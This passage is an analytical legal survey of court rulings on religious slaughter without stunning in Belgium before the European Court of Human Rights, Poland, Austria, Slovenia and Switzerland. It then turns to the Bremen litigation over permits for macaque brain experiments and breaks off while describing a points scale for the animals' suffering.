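The Jewish and Muslim complainants who had lost in the Belgian Constitutional Court challenged the Flemish and Walloon decrees before the European Court of Human Rights in March 2022. They were seven Muslim organisations and thirteen individuals, seven of them Jewish residents of Antwerp. The Court dismissed the complaints of two men from Brussels, where the decrees do not apply, and examined the rest.

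Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights lists the only aims for which a state may limit religious practice, and animal welfare is not among them. The Court of Justice had not faced this difficulty. On 13 February 2024, in *Executief van de Moslims van België and Others v. Belgium*, seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no violation because they counted animal welfare as part of public morals, which is one of those aims. *Judgment concerning Belgium* (2024), the court's notice, states that the court had never before considered whether animal welfare could fall under one of the aims in Article 9.

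### A French case about kosher meat

Belgium first argued that the decrees did not limit freedom of religion. It relied on *Cha'are Shalom Ve Tsedek v. France*, a June 2000 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. Cha'are Shalom Ve Tsedek was an ultra-Orthodox association with about 40,000 adherents. Its members ate only *glatt* meat, which comes from animals whose lungs have passed a strict inspection after slaughter, and they thought the official Jewish slaughterers no longer inspected the lungs thoroughly. France exempted religious slaughter from stunning, but only slaughterers authorised by a state-approved religious body could perform it. The state had approved the body that represented most French Jews but refused to approve the association.

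The court found no violation of freedom of religion, by twelve votes to five. It held that a slaughter rule interferes with this freedom only if it prevents believers from eating meat that meets their own religious standards. The association could easily get *glatt* meat from Belgium, and some butchers in France sold it too. Seven judges argued in a joint dissent that other sources of meat were irrelevant to whether the state had restricted the rite.

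In 2024 the judges distinguished the Belgian case from the French one, because the French rule organised religious slaughter whereas the Belgian decrees prohibited it without stunning. They also rejected Belgium's argument that stunning was too small a part of the rite to matter. They reasoned that a neutral state may not assess whether a belief is legitimate, and that disagreement among Jews or among Muslims does not deprive the stricter believers of protection.

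The distinction is sound, but it does not explain what happened to the test from 2000. Later in the judgment, the court found that the applicants had not shown that suitable meat was harder to get. Under the old test, that would have meant no interference, and Belgium would not have had to justify its decrees. The court now considers access to meat only when it asks whether the interference is proportionate. This helps believers, because the state has to justify the restriction even if believers can import their meat.

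### From fox hunting to public morals

The most important precedent for the European Court of Human Rights' reasoning on morals concerned fox hunting. Hunting wild mammals with dogs became a crime in Scotland in 2002 and in England and Wales in 2004, and hunters complained that the bans violated several Convention rights, including freedom of assembly. In November 2009 the court declared their complaints inadmissible in *Friend, The Countryside Alliance and Others v. the United Kingdom*. It found that the bans did not restrict assembly as such, because hunters could still meet and follow an artificial trail. It added that even if they had restricted it, the bans protected morals, because the legislature judged this way of killing for sport cruel and ethically objectionable.

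The hunters raised two objections that also bear on slaughter. They argued that an official inquiry, the Burns Report, had drawn no conclusion on whether hunting caused unnecessary suffering, and that nobody claimed hunting corrupted the people who took part. The court answered that members of parliament had debated the matter at length and were entitled to decide as they did.

The 2024 judgment cites this decision on hunting to show that preventing animal suffering can justify limiting a Convention right. That is correct, but the court had found no interference in that case and discussed morals only as a fallback. It also stressed that states have more latitude over social gatherings than over political ones. Hunting is a pastime, whereas religious slaughter is a form of religious observance, which Article 9 expressly protects. The decision therefore supports the aim of the Belgian decrees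 much better than it supports their proportionality.

The European Court of Human Rights also cited two of its judgments on campaigners' freedom of expression. In *PETA Deutschland v. Germany* (2012), it upheld an injunction against posters that showed concentration camp inmates next to animals on factory farms. The other, from 2014, concerned the German group Tierbefreier. In both cases the court accepted that animal protection is a matter of general interest. In such cases that interest strengthens the campaigner's claim to speak, so they offer little support for using it to restrict a right.

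These precedents did not settle the question, so the judges built the rest of the argument themselves:

1. The Convention does not protect animal welfare as such, and courts must interpret the aims in Article 9 narrowly.
2. Morals are not only about human dignity in relations between people. The Convention does not require states to uphold human rights without any regard to animal suffering.
3. Morals change, so the "living instrument" approach, which the Court of Justice had also used, applies to the reasons for limiting rights as well as to the rights themselves.
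4. Many people in Flanders and Wallonia regard animal welfare as a moral value, as the almost unanimous votes in both parliaments confirm. Other European states have passed similar laws.

The judges saw no need to decide whether the decrees also protected the rights of people who care about animals, which was the Belgian Constitutional Court's weaker argument. Verniers (2024), in *Executief van de Moslims van België and Others v. Belgium*, compares the judges' reasoning to a World Trade Organization ruling in which the Appellate Body accepted that the EU could ban seal products to protect public morals. Justifying animal protection by public morals was therefore not new in international law, but seal traders have no fundamental right to export.

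The court said that it was not weighing two rights of equal value. The Convention guarantees freedom of religion and does not mention animals. This difference gave the applicants little advantage in the rest of the judgment, because the court left most of the weighing to Belgium.

### Why the judges deferred to Belgium

The margin of appreciation is wider when European states disagree. The court found no clear consensus on stunning but a gradual shift towards protecting animals, and concluded that Belgium's margin could not be narrow.

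The court's evidence for the shift was poor. The judgment takes its list of countries from the Flemish parliamentary papers, which name ten European states with a general ban on slaughter without stunning. The ten include the United Kingdom, where such slaughter is legal for religious purposes, and Germany, where believers can obtain permits. Finland's ban covers only the province of Åland. In the rest of Finland, and in Estonia, Lithuania and Slovakia, slaughtermen must stun the animal during the cut or right after it. Even counting these countries, only a minority of the 46 members of the Council of Europe, to which the court belongs, restrict the practice. Belgium told the judges that only eight EU states permitted slaughter without prior stunning, although the European Commission had told the Court of Justice that most did. The trend is real, but the applicants were closer to the truth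 when they said that most states allow the practice.

The judges then examined how carefully legislators and courts had already considered the matter. This approach comes from a case brought by Animal Defenders International, which wanted to broadcast a television advert against keeping primates in zoos and circuses but was stopped by Britain's ban on political advertising. The court upheld the ban in 2013 by nine votes to eight, according to Swan Turton's *Europe Upholds UK Ban on Broadcast Political Advertisements*, a law firm's note. The court held that when someone challenges a general rule, the quality of the parliamentary and judicial review behind the rule affects how much freedom the state has.

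Belgium did well on this test because the regional parliaments had consulted the people affected and explained why they considered the duty to stun compatible with freedom of religion. Two courts had then reviewed the resulting legislation in the light of Article 9.

The Court records the Conseil d'État's warnings that abolishing the exemption would be disproportionate, but does not discuss them when it praises the legislative process. This omission weakens that part of the judgment. A parliament may reject legal advice, but a court that relies on the quality of the process should explain why the rejection was reasonable.

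The court's reliance on the two earlier rulings is also partly circular. The Court of Justice had relied on Strasbourg case law when it deferred to the Flemish Parliament, and the Constitutional Court had largely followed the Court of Justice. By citing both rulings as thorough reviews, the Strasbourg judges relied in part on deference that their own case law had encouraged. They noted that the Court of Justice could base its ruling on Article 13 TFEU, but replied that the Convention covers animal welfare through public morals. This makes animal welfare a legitimate aim but does not establish how much weight it should have.

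### Reversible stunning and the concurring judges

The court said that a limit on religious practice is proportionate only if no milder measure would achieve the aim. It accepted the parliaments' conclusion that no milder measure would reduce suffering enough, and described reversible stunning as the proportionate alternative they had sought for believers. It said it was not its role to decide whether this alternative satisfied the applicants' religions.

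All seven judges agreed with the result, but three objected to parts of the reasoning. Pauliine Koskelo, joined by Egidijus Kūris, argued that the court had misstated its own test. In several Grand Chamber judgments, including *Animal Defenders* and a case on compulsory vaccination, the court had asked only whether the legislature stayed within its margin. If a state always had to prove that no less restrictive measure would work, the margin would disappear. Kūris also still objected to confining the review to the quality of the process.

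Saadet Yüksel also thought that the court gave too much attention to the least restrictive means, but her reason was that judges who accept reversible stunning as an adequate concession appear to be deciding which kind of slaughter is halal or kosher "enough". She wanted them to begin with the balance between the believers' rights and public morals, and to look more closely at how Belgium had struck it. Yüksel's opinion does address religious freedom, although Verniers says that neither opinion addresses the core issues of religious freedom or animal welfare.

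Her point is more serious for the applicants, who reject reversible stunning and so gain nothing from the concession. The provision that lets slaughtermen stun cattle right after the cut is a better example of a milder rule, but the court does not mention it in its reasoning on proportionality.

Finally, the court noted that neither Flanders nor Wallonia bans meat from places that allow slaughter without stunning, such as Brussels, and that the applicants had not shown that this meat had become harder to obtain. It admitted that the exemption in Brussels might cast doubt on how important animal welfare is in Belgium, but it accepted that the regions of a federal state can make different laws.

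Granet and van Calster (2024), in *The Unkindest Cut of All?*, object to this argument on two grounds. Like Hehemann, they worry that the supply will shrink as more states adopt bans. The French association of 2000 was buying its *glatt* meat in Belgium. Granet and van Calster also argue that the rite matters as well as the meat. A state that banned Catholics from consecrating the host would restrict their religion even if they could import consecrated hosts. This second objection is hard to answer in the case of Muslims who want to carry out the sacrifice locally at the Feast of Sacrifice, but it is weaker for a believer who only buys from a butcher.

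### Hunters, anglers and fish farms

The applicants also claimed discrimination in three respects, and the court rejected each claim:

- **Compared with hunters and anglers**, who need not stun animals. The court held that the situations were not comparable, because hunters and anglers kill wild animals in different conditions, and farmed fish live in water.
- **Compared with the general population**, whom the decrees allegedly treat the same as believers. The court replied that the decrees do treat believers differently, since they require reversible stunning for religious slaughter.
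- **Compared with each other**, because Jewish applicants said that their rules are stricter than Muslim ones. The court did not consider the difference relevant.

The Court's answer on fish is the least convincing. Verniers, who welcomes protection for animals, points out that farmed fish also have welfare needs and that EFSA has published many opinions on how to stun them. The fact that fish live in water does not justify caring less about how they die. Ni Chinneide and van de Graaf (2024), in *Animal Welfare v Religious Freedom*, add that Belgian fishing clubs stock their ponds with farmed fish and that some countries allow hunters to release farm-reared animals, so the line between farmed and wild animals is less clear than the Court assumes.

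The court found the situations not comparable, so Belgium did not have to justify the exemption for hunting. Its parliaments could still have restricted hunting, as Britain did when it banned hunting with dogs.

### Majority morals and a minority's rite

Critics of the judgment object above all that it lets a majority restrict a minority's religion by calling its own view moral. Zellick, an English lawyer, makes a version of this criticism in *Judicial hubris in Strasbourg?* (2025). According to *Strasbourg's silence on ritual slaughter sparks outrage* (2025), New Law Journal's summary of his article, he argues that the court weakened the requirement of necessity and failed to protect minorities from interference by the majority. Ni Chinneide and van de Graaf add that a good legislative process does not solve the problem, because a parliament can listen to a minority and then outvote it.

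The Muslim organisations among the applicants said that the real aim was to impose stunning on Muslims, because, they argued, the parliaments had never seriously examined how to improve industrial slaughter. Courthouse News describes the supporters of the laws as a mix of animal rights groups and far-right, anti-Muslim politicians. But no member of either parliament voted against the decrees, so the support cannot have come from the far right alone.

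The court answered that the margin of appreciation has limits, that the parliaments had taken the believers' rights into account, and that the decrees rested on a scientific consensus about suffering. The last reason is the best, because it distinguishes the stunning requirement from a rule based on dislike of a foreign custom. When the court upheld France's ban on full-face veils in 2014, it accepted a "choice of society" about how people should live together. The Belgian decrees, by contrast, prevent animal pain, which exists whatever the majority thinks of the rite.

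But the judges used the same phrase in 2024, and took the near-unanimous votes as evidence that animal welfare was a shared value. A large majority does not show that a view should outweigh a minority's right. One way to test the view is to ask whether the majority also accepts restrictions on its own habits. The German Constitutional Court did this in 2002, when it counted the exemptions for hunting in the believers' favour. The Strasbourg court mentioned hunting only when it considered discrimination, and declared the comparison irrelevant. The objection therefore shows that the court hardly tested how much weight Belgium gave animal welfare in practice, though not that animal welfare is an improper aim.

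### After the judgment

The Muslim and Jewish organisations asked for a rehearing before the Grand Chamber, the court's highest formation. A panel of five judges refused, according to Belga News Agency's *European Court of Human Rights closes case on slaughter without stunning*, and the judgment became final on 24 June 2024. Zellick calls the refusal a missed opportunity. It left open Koskelo's question of whether states must show that no milder measure would work.

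In May 2024 the court also declared inadmissible a complaint, unrelated to animals, by three young Muslim women who could not wear headscarves at their Flemish secondary schools (European Court of Human Rights, *Inadmissibility decision concerning Belgium*, 2024).

*Briefing Note Non Stun Slaughter* (2025), from the campaign group A-LAW, presents the slaughter ruling to readers in Britain, where religious slaughter is still exempt from stunning. A government can cite the ruling to defend a ban on slaughter without stunning, but nobody can use it to demand one, because the judges expressly declined to decide whether the Convention requires stunning. Believers who challenge a ban in another country can still try to prove that they can no longer get meat slaughtered according to their religion, which the Belgian applicants did not prove.

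## Slaughter bans in Poland, Austria and Slovenia

National constitutional courts disagreed about compulsory stunning before the European Court of Human Rights accepted animal welfare as part of public morals in 2024. Austria's court in 1998 and Poland's in 2014 protected slaughter without stunning, while Slovenia's upheld a ban on it in 2018. Switzerland has had a ban since 1893, when voters wrote one into the constitution.

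### How Poland came to have a ban

Poland's Animal Protection Act of 1997 originally exempted religious slaughter from stunning. Parliament repealed the exemption in 2002 while adapting the Act to European law, although the directive then in force exempted religious slaughter. In 2004 the agriculture minister restored the exemption by regulation.

On 27 November 2012, after a challenge by the Prosecutor General, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal (2012) struck down the minister's exemption because a minister may not change a statute by regulation. It did not decide whether the constitution allowed a ban. The judges set the exemption to lapse on 31 December, the day before the EU's slaughter regulation began to apply, to give the authorities time to settle the matter.

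The minister wrote to the European Commission on 27 December that Poland would ban slaughter without stunning in slaughterhouses, which EU law allowed as a stricter national rule. The government then proposed to legalise religious slaughter, but the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, rejected its bill on 12 July 2013. The ban lasted from 1 January 2013 to 12 December 2014, according to Plywaczewski and Guzik Makaruk, in *Racjonalny ustawodawca a racjonalne sadownictwo*. Offenders risked up to two years in prison.

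For a time lawyers disagreed about whether the ban applied to Jews. A 1997 act on Jewish religious communities says that these communities "take care of" ritual slaughter. JTA's *Polish court asks Constitutional Tribunal to rule on ritual slaughter ban* (2013) reports that, because of this act, the chief prosecutor in Białystok saw no offence in the slaughter of a cow at Tykocin in March 2013. A court in Białystok nevertheless asked the Tribunal whether the ban was constitutional.

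### The Jewish communities and the export trade

The Association of Jewish Religious Communities brought K 52/13, the case that decided the matter. In Poland a religious organisation can ask the Tribunal to review a statute that concerns its activities, so the Association did not have to wait for a slaughterer to be convicted.

The Sejm argued that the act on the Jewish communities already let them slaughter animals for their own needs. The Constitutional Tribunal rejected this reading in *Ritual Slaughter K 52/13* (2014), holding that the act only lists the communities' tasks and that treating it as a permit would have favoured Jews over Muslims.

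Few people in Poland need such meat. In the 2011 census slightly over 7,500 people gave their ethnicity as Jewish, and the president of an association of progressive Jewish communities estimated that one cow a month would be enough for the country's Orthodox families. Yet slaughterhouses killed more than 160,000 cattle and almost 5 million birds without stunning in 2011, according to ministry figures that Judge Wojciech Hermeliński quotes in his dissent. They also slaughtered almost 53 million birds and 62,000 cattle under religious rules after stunning them. The ban therefore affected most religious slaughter of cattle but less than a tenth of religious slaughter of poultry.

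Most of this meat went abroad. The Forward's *Polish court strikes down kosher slaughter ban* puts halal and kosher meat exports before the ban at $500 million. Hermeliński, citing the ministry, writes that kosher meat made up about 30% of Poland's beef exports. That share is uncertain because the ministry told the Tribunal that it had no official data on such exports. The Association's lawyer said at the hearing that his client wanted only to supply Jews in Poland and did not intend to legalise exports.

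### Why animal welfare was not enough

The Tribunal ruled for the Association on 10 December 2014. *A "Stunning" Decision of the Polish Constitutional Tribunal* (Śledzińska-Simon, 2015) reports a vote of nine to five. The majority held that slaughter by religious rules is a rite, that the constitution protects it even if most people dislike it, and that the state may not judge whether the belief behind it is valid. Because the ban limited freedom of religion, it needed a ground that the constitution recognises.

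Article 53(5) of the Polish constitution allows parliament to limit the practice of religion only when necessary for one of five aims: state security, public order, health, morals, and the rights of others. Article 31(3), the general clause for limiting other rights, also lists the natural environment. The judges considered the difference deliberate, and added that "environment" in its basic meaning covers only wild animals. Parliament's actual reason for the ban, concern for farm animals, was on neither list. Poland's constitution has no clause on protecting animals that could have supplied this aim.

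The Prosecutor General defended the ban on grounds of health, morals and, in a sense, the rights of others. The judges saw no direct link between the ban and other people's rights. On health, he argued that slaughter without stunning could contaminate the meat. The judges replied that most EU states allowed such slaughter under strict controls, and that parliament had never given health as its reason for the ban.

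On morals, the majority first pointed to the established view, which Austria's court shared, that morals concern relations between people. It expected this might change "in the near future". It then held that the ban would be unnecessary even if morals did cover the treatment of animals, for these reasons:

- Animals can suffer when slaughterers stun them too, and research had not shown that religious slaughter hurts more in every case. While society accepts killing animals for food, it does not need to ban this one method.
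- Respect for religion is itself one of Polish society's moral values. The state would need weighty arguments to impose the majority's morals on a minority's rite.

The judges also found the ban disproportionate because the law did not require stunning in other cases. Hunters and anglers do not have to stun animals, and neither do owners who kill poultry, rabbits or hares at home. EU law prevented Poland from keeping out meat from unstunned animals, and the press had reported that traders were sending live Polish animals abroad for slaughter. Because of the ban, animals could therefore endure a long journey as well as slaughter without stunning.

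The point about transport is good, but the point about pain is weak, because hardly any rule could pass a test that requires one method to be worse "in every case". Hermeliński compared the two methods as competent slaughterers perform them. The unstunned animal is conscious when its throat is cut and the stunned one is not, so he had no doubt that the unstunned animal suffers more. He also objected that the majority mentioned failures only in ordinary slaughter, although one veterinary report had recorded up to 60 knife strokes on a single animal.

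### The dissents

Five of the fourteen judges dissented, but none of them would have upheld the ban against Jews who slaughter for their own needs. Stanisław Rymar agreed with the Sejm that the act on the Jewish communities already allowed such slaughter, and would have closed the case without a ruling. Hermeliński, Teresa Liszcz, Piotr Tuleja and Sławomira Wronkowska-Jaśkiewicz thought the ban was unconstitutional only to the extent that it prevented believers in Poland from meeting their religious needs.

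These four objected above all to exports. The Polish constitution guarantees freedom of religion to people under Polish jurisdiction, and Wronkowska-Jaśkiewicz argued that a producer or exporter of meat is not practising a religion. Exporters could at most invoke economic freedom, and nobody had asked the Tribunal to rule on that. The majority replied that exports were a secondary matter for parliament to settle. Hermeliński answered that by lifting the entire ban, the judges had also decided the question of exports. He was right, since exports became legal again as soon as the judgment took effect, leaving parliament to restrict them. Verfassungsblog's *Ritual Animal Slaughter and Public Morality* (2015) similarly argues that a total ban is excessive where religion is concerned, but that the balance is less clear for trade without a religious purpose.

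The dissenters also objected that the Tribunal had gone beyond the application. Hermeliński would have ruled only on Jewish slaughter. Liszcz accepted that Muslims should benefit too, because the law would otherwise treat the two religions unequally, but she feared that a ruling on "religious rites" in general might let an unregistered sect kill dogs or cats. Hermeliński also wanted the Tribunal to wait and hear a similar application from the Ombudsman, who could have spoken for Muslims and for opponents of such slaughter. The Constitutional Tribunal (2015) considered that application separately, in a closed session that November.

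The third dispute was about how much animals count. Four of the dissenters and two judges who objected only to the majority's reasons, Stanisław Biernat and Mirosław Granat, held that morals already cover the treatment of animals. Hermeliński cited a 2013 poll in which 65% of respondents opposed allowing religious slaughter. Liszcz also invoked the rights of others, arguing that people who care about animals suffer from knowing how the animals die. The Belgian Constitutional Court later used a similar argument.

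Tuleja did the weighing that he and Granat found missing from the majority's reasons. He counted in favour of religion its importance in the constitution and the rite's importance to believers. He also thought that the rite was not considerably crueller than some methods that involve stunning. On the other side he placed a moral norm against avoidable suffering, which no article of the constitution mentions. He concluded that religion prevailed, but only for slaughter that serves the needs of the religious communities. All six judges who regarded animal welfare as a matter of morals still found a total ban excessive.

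### Austria in 1998 and Slovenia in 2018

Austria's Constitutional Court had ruled on the question sixteen years earlier, in case B 3028/97 of 17 December 1998. The Polish judges cite it as holding that freedom of religion covers slaughter without stunning, and that morals concern how people treat each other. According to Tuleja, the Austrian court worded its ruling more narrowly than the Polish majority did, tying it to the needs of religious communities, and Austria's parliament then limited such slaughter without difficulty. Austria had no constitutional clause on animals at the time.

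Article 72 of Slovenia's constitution requires parliament to regulate by law how animals are protected from cruelty. Slovenia's Animal Protection Act makes stunning mandatory even for religious slaughter, and exempts only poultry, rabbits and hares that people kill outside a slaughterhouse for their own consumption. The Slovenian Muslim community and a private individual challenged the rule because it prevented Muslims from slaughtering in Slovenia for the Feast of Sacrifice and for everyday meals. They argued that its only effect was to make Muslims import their meat or go abroad for the rite.

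On 25 April 2018 the Constitutional Court unanimously upheld the rule in case U-I-140/14. Pogłódek (2025), in *Glosa do decyzji Sądu Konstytucyjnego Republiki Słowenii z 25 kwietnia 2018 r*, a commentary that approves of the ruling, sets out its reasoning:

1. Slaughter without stunning is necessary to meet Islamic dietary rules, so the duty to stun interferes with freedom of religion.
2. Since the constitution orders parliament to protect animals from cruelty, their protection is a public interest that can justify limiting rights. It is also part of morals, which in modern times no longer concern only relations between people.
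3. The applicants had not proved that stunning fails to improve the animals' welfare, or that a milder measure would protect them equally well.
4. Without the rule, animals would suffer additional pain and stress between the cut and the loss of consciousness. The rule makes halal meat harder to get, partly because of the cost, but Muslims can still import it.

The third step differs most from the Polish reasoning. Both courts faced contested evidence, but the Polish majority resolved the uncertainty in favour of the believers, while the Slovenian judges resolved it in favour of the state. The Slovenian judges also praised the rule as consistent and neutral between religions. They had less reason to call it consistent, because it exempts poultry and rabbits killed at home, an exception the Polish majority had held against its own parliament.

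### The Swiss vote of 1893

Switzerland's ban on slaughter without stunning was a reaction to a federal decision in favour of Jews. Aargau and Bern had banned the practice, and the federal authorities found their bans incompatible with freedom of worship. Animal protection societies in German-speaking Switzerland then collected signatures for a constitutional ban. On 20 August 1893 about 60% of voters approved it, against the recommendation of the government and parliament. It was the first popular initiative held under a right Swiss citizens had gained two years earlier.

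Some supporters wanted to spare animals pain, but the campaign also drew on hostility to Jews, who had gained full freedom of worship only in the constitution of 1874. The new article affected the religious practice of almost no one else. The government proposed relaxing the ban in 2001 but dropped the plan in 2002 after strong opposition, including from animal protection groups.

### Which difference mattered

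| Country and date | What the constitution said about animals | Scope of the ban | Imports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Switzerland**, 1893 | It contained the ban itself | All slaughter of livestock | Legal | Voters imposed the ban |
| **Austria**, 1998 | Nothing | Slaughter without stunning | Legal | Court protected slaughter for believers' needs |
| **Poland**, 2014 | Nothing | All slaughter of vertebrates in slaughterhouses | Legal | Tribunal lifted the ban, including for exports |
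| **Slovenia**, 2018 | Parliament must protect animals from cruelty | All slaughter except poultry, rabbits and hares at home | Legal | Court upheld the ban |

Imports do not explain why the courts reached different results, because believers could buy meat from abroad in all four countries. The Slovenian judges thought imports made the burden on Muslims bearable, whereas the Polish majority took them as a sign that a national ban achieves little. The scope of the bans does not explain much either, since the Polish and Slovenian bans were almost equally strict.

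The date of a ruling is a more plausible explanation for the different outcomes. The later court rulings favour animals, and the Belgian judgments of 2021 continue the trend. But the Polish and Slovenian rulings came less than three and a half years apart, and both courts worked under the same EU regulation.

Constitutional text best explains why the Slovenian and Polish rulings differ. Slovenia's constitution requires parliament to protect animals by law, so the judges could weigh one constitutional interest against another. The Polish majority had only a statute to set against a fundamental right, and even Tuleja gave animals less weight because the constitution does not mention them.

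A constitutional clause on animal protection allows a ban on slaughter without stunning but does not require one. Germany's courts kept the exemption for believers after 2002 because parliament had created it, and Slovenia's court likewise accepted its parliament's decision not to have one. Belgium's Constitutional Court upheld the Flemish decree without such a clause, but it could rely on the Court of Justice, which had already accepted animal welfare as an aim under EU law.

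## Permits for macaque brain research in Bremen

Germany's longest dispute over how to weigh the constitutional protection of animals against freedom of research concerns Andreas Kreiter, a neuroscientist at the University of Bremen who experiments on macaques. The city first refused him a permit in 2008. He won the first round of litigation in 2014. A second round began in 2023 and is still undecided.

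### What happens to the monkeys

Kreiter studies how nerve cells exchange signals while the brain works on a task. His main hypothesis is that cells form temporary networks by synchronising their electrical rhythms. To test it, he has to record the activity of nerve cells very precisely in an animal that is awake and concentrating. The city's administrative court, the Verwaltungsgericht Bremen (2026), outlines the procedure in an order of 2 March 2026:

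1. The researchers operate on the monkey to attach a holder to its skull and to make openings for electrodes.
2. They control how much the monkey drinks, and use this to train it to solve visual tasks.
3. The monkey does the tasks in a "primate chair" while the holder keeps its head still.
4. Electrodes in its brain record the activity.

The monkeys' access to water is limited throughout the weeks they work, not only during sessions. Kreiter also hopes his findings will help treat epilepsy and control prostheses, according to DRZE's *Basic research on primates in Bremen*.

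### What "ethically justifiable" means

The authority must permit an experiment that meets the conditions in the Animal Protection Act. The experiment must be indispensable for a recognised purpose, such as basic research, that no other method can achieve. Researchers may use primates for basic research only if no other species would serve the purpose. The expected pain, suffering and harm to the animals must be "ethically justifiable" in view of the purpose.

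Bremen's authority no longer disputes that Kreiter has no alternative method. One of its experts had argued that only 1.7% of current studies in the field use or mention primates, so there must be other ways to reach the goal. In an order of 17 April 2024, the Verwaltungsgericht Bremen (2024) replied that an alternative method must be able to answer this researcher's particular question. A scientist can therefore define his question so narrowly that only his own method will answer it, but the authority can still object that the answer to such a narrow question is not worth the suffering.

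That objection concerns the last condition. Although the condition contains the word "ethically", German courts treat it as a legal question and weigh the burden on the animals against the importance of the research. Directive 2010/63/EU, which governs animal experiments, requires the same harm-benefit analysis.

For the animals' side, the directive provides four grades of severity:

- Non-recovery: the animal is under general anaesthesia throughout and never wakes up.
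- Mild: the animal feels slight pain or distress for a short time.
- Moderate: one example is surgery under anaesthesia and with painkillers that leaves the animal in pain or unwell afterwards. The directive expressly mentions opening the skull.
- Severe: the animal suffers severe pain, distress or fear, or moderate pain, distress or fear for a long time.

The grade depends on the worst effect that an individual animal is likely to suffer after the researchers have made every suitable improvement, and they cannot lower it by averaging over the group. Housing, handling, the length of the experiment and accumulated burdens all count, but what happened to the animal before the researcher acquired it generally does not. One of the authority's experts gave great weight to the monkeys' early separation from their mothers, but the judges held that the German Primate Center in Göttingen, which supplies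 the monkeys, was responsible for that.

The law has no comparable scale for the importance of research. Basic research ranks neither above nor below applied research. Judges ask what use the knowledge might have, how much this project would contribute, what it has achieved so far, and how other scientists rate it, as shown by publications, citations and grants. The knowledge must at least be able to benefit people, animals or the environment. Bremen's authority also demanded that a clinical benefit be likely in the near future, but the court found no such requirement in the law.

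A stricter rule allows experiments that cause lasting or repeated "significant" pain or suffering only if the results are likely to be of outstanding importance. The authority took "significant" to mean anything more than trivial. The court took it to mean severe, because the directive sets its own upper limit at severe pain. On the court's reading, the rule applies to Kreiter's experiments only if somebody proves that the suffering is severe.

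In both rounds the authority also argued that society increasingly rejects animal experiments. The judges refused to count this as a separate factor. They pointed out that nobody could say whose values should matter, those of Bremen, Germany, Europe or the world, and that parliament had not banned basic research on primates. Two months earlier, in a Belgian case, the European Court of Human Rights had accepted changing attitudes to animals as a reason for limiting religious freedom. The two rulings are compatible because elected parliaments in Belgium had turned the new attitudes into law, whereas the authority in Bremen wanted to apply them without a new law.

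### The first round, 2008 to 2014

Bremen had given Kreiter temporary permits since 1998, amid protests from animal rights activists. After the refusal in 2008, the administrative court let him continue provisionally with no more than 28 macaques, the average number he had kept that year. In August 2009 the authority rejected his objection because it considered the animals' distress too great, so he and the university sued. In May 2010 the administrative court told the authority to decide again.

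Bremen's higher administrative court went further and ruled for Kreiter on 11 December 2012 (case 1 A 180/10). After hearing an expert, it rated the burden on the monkeys as moderate at most. It rated the importance of the research as at least high and perhaps outstanding, relying on a report that the authority itself had commissioned in 2011, which ranked the German groups in the field among the top tenth worldwide.

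On 20 January 2014 the Federal Administrative Court refused to allow a further appeal (case 3 B 29.13), which made the judgment final. The rector of the University of Bremen was relieved that his colleague could continue without further interruption.

### How much the authority may decide

The Federal Administrative Court also ruled that an authority has no margin of judgment when it decides whether an experiment is ethically justifiable. The Basic Law guarantees effective judicial protection, so judges must review official decisions in full unless a statute leaves the final assessment to the authority. The Animal Protection Act does not, and the court considered judges able to do the weighing for animal experiments themselves.

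The authority had even less say over the science. Until 2021 a researcher had only to give a scientifically reasoned account of why the experiment met the conditions. The higher administrative court concluded in 2012 that officials and judges could check whether the researcher's account of the experiment's importance was plausible, but could not replace it with their own. It feared that they would otherwise impose unscientific standards on scientists. The Giessen court had given officials more power in 2003, letting them examine a researcher's reasons for themselves.

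Critics soon objected that these rules broke EU law. *German Animal Welfare Act in breach with Directive 2010/63/EU*, an article in the journal ALTEX, attributed the outcome in Bremen to the wording of the Act in both its old and new versions. The objection was sound as far as the science was concerned, because an authority cannot properly weigh harm against benefit if it has to accept the applicant's own plausible estimate of the benefit.

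The European Commission objected to the same rule in infringement proceedings against Germany, and parliament changed the Act with effect from 26 June 2021. The conditions must now be "justified" from a scientific or educational point of view.

| Question | Under the 2012 judgment | Since June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| How heavy is the burden on the animals? | The authority examines it, and the court reviews this in full | Unchanged |
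| How important is the research? | The authority and the court check only whether the researcher's account is plausible | The authority examines it, and the court reviews this in full |
| Does the importance justify the burden? | The authority decides, and the court reviews this in full | Unchanged |

The amendment let the authority investigate but did not give it the final decision. In 2024 the Bremen court found that neither the directive nor the amended Act gives officials a margin of judgment. To refuse a permit, an authority therefore needs evidence that convinces a judge.

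Over 99% of animal experiments still receive a permit, according to an analysis in *ÄgT-Journal 2/2026* (2026), the magazine of Ärzte gegen Tierversuche, a doctors' association that opposes such experiments. But courts can uphold refusals. In August 2026 a Cologne court dismissed a lawsuit by a Bonn professor who wanted to sew mice together for malaria research, according to the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger article *Professorin will Mäuse aneinander nähen*.

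### The refusal of 2023

On 14 August 2023 Kreiter applied for a five-year permit starting on 1 December 2023. He wanted to keep using his existing monkeys, 17 at the time and 16 by March 2026, and to add ten new ones. The university's animal welfare officer supported the application. The advisory commission on animal experiments recommended approval, and the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment found that no alternative method existed.

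The senator for health, who heads the authority, refused the permit on 13 November 2023. She relied on reports she had commissioned, which described the burden on the animals as severe or worse, and she rated the expected knowledge and its usefulness as low. The German Animal Welfare Federation (Deutscher Tierschutzbund) welcomed the decision in a press release, *A strong signal for animal welfare and modern science*, and added that severe suffering might distort the results. If so, suffering would count against the experiment both as a harm to the animals and because it would make the research less valuable.

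Kreiter lodged an objection and asked the administrative court for an interim order. In April 2024 the court granted most of his request (5 V 2729/23) because it considered the authority's evidence inadequate. The authority commissioned more reports and rejected the objection on 21 May 2025. Kreiter then brought the main action (5 K 1669/25) and applied for a second interim order (5 V 3101/25). The court ruled on that application on 2 March 2026. Its press release, Verwaltungsgericht Bremen's *Erneuter Eilantrag auf Fortführung von Tierversuchen an der Universität Bremen* (2026), misprints the docket numbers of the 2024 order and the main action.

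### Points for suffering

The most ambitious report came from Bremen's animal protection commissioner, a vet, who evaluated records of 20 monkeys from Kreiter's earlier experiments. She separately scored the burdens of water restriction, operations, work in the chair with a fixed head, and other anaesthetics and blood samples. Starting from the highest of these scores, she added points for burdens that accumulated, such as repeated operations or continuous water restriction, and for permanent ones, such as the holder protruding from the head. A total of up to 2.5 points meant a mild burden, 3 to 6.5 a moderate one, and 7 or more a severe one.

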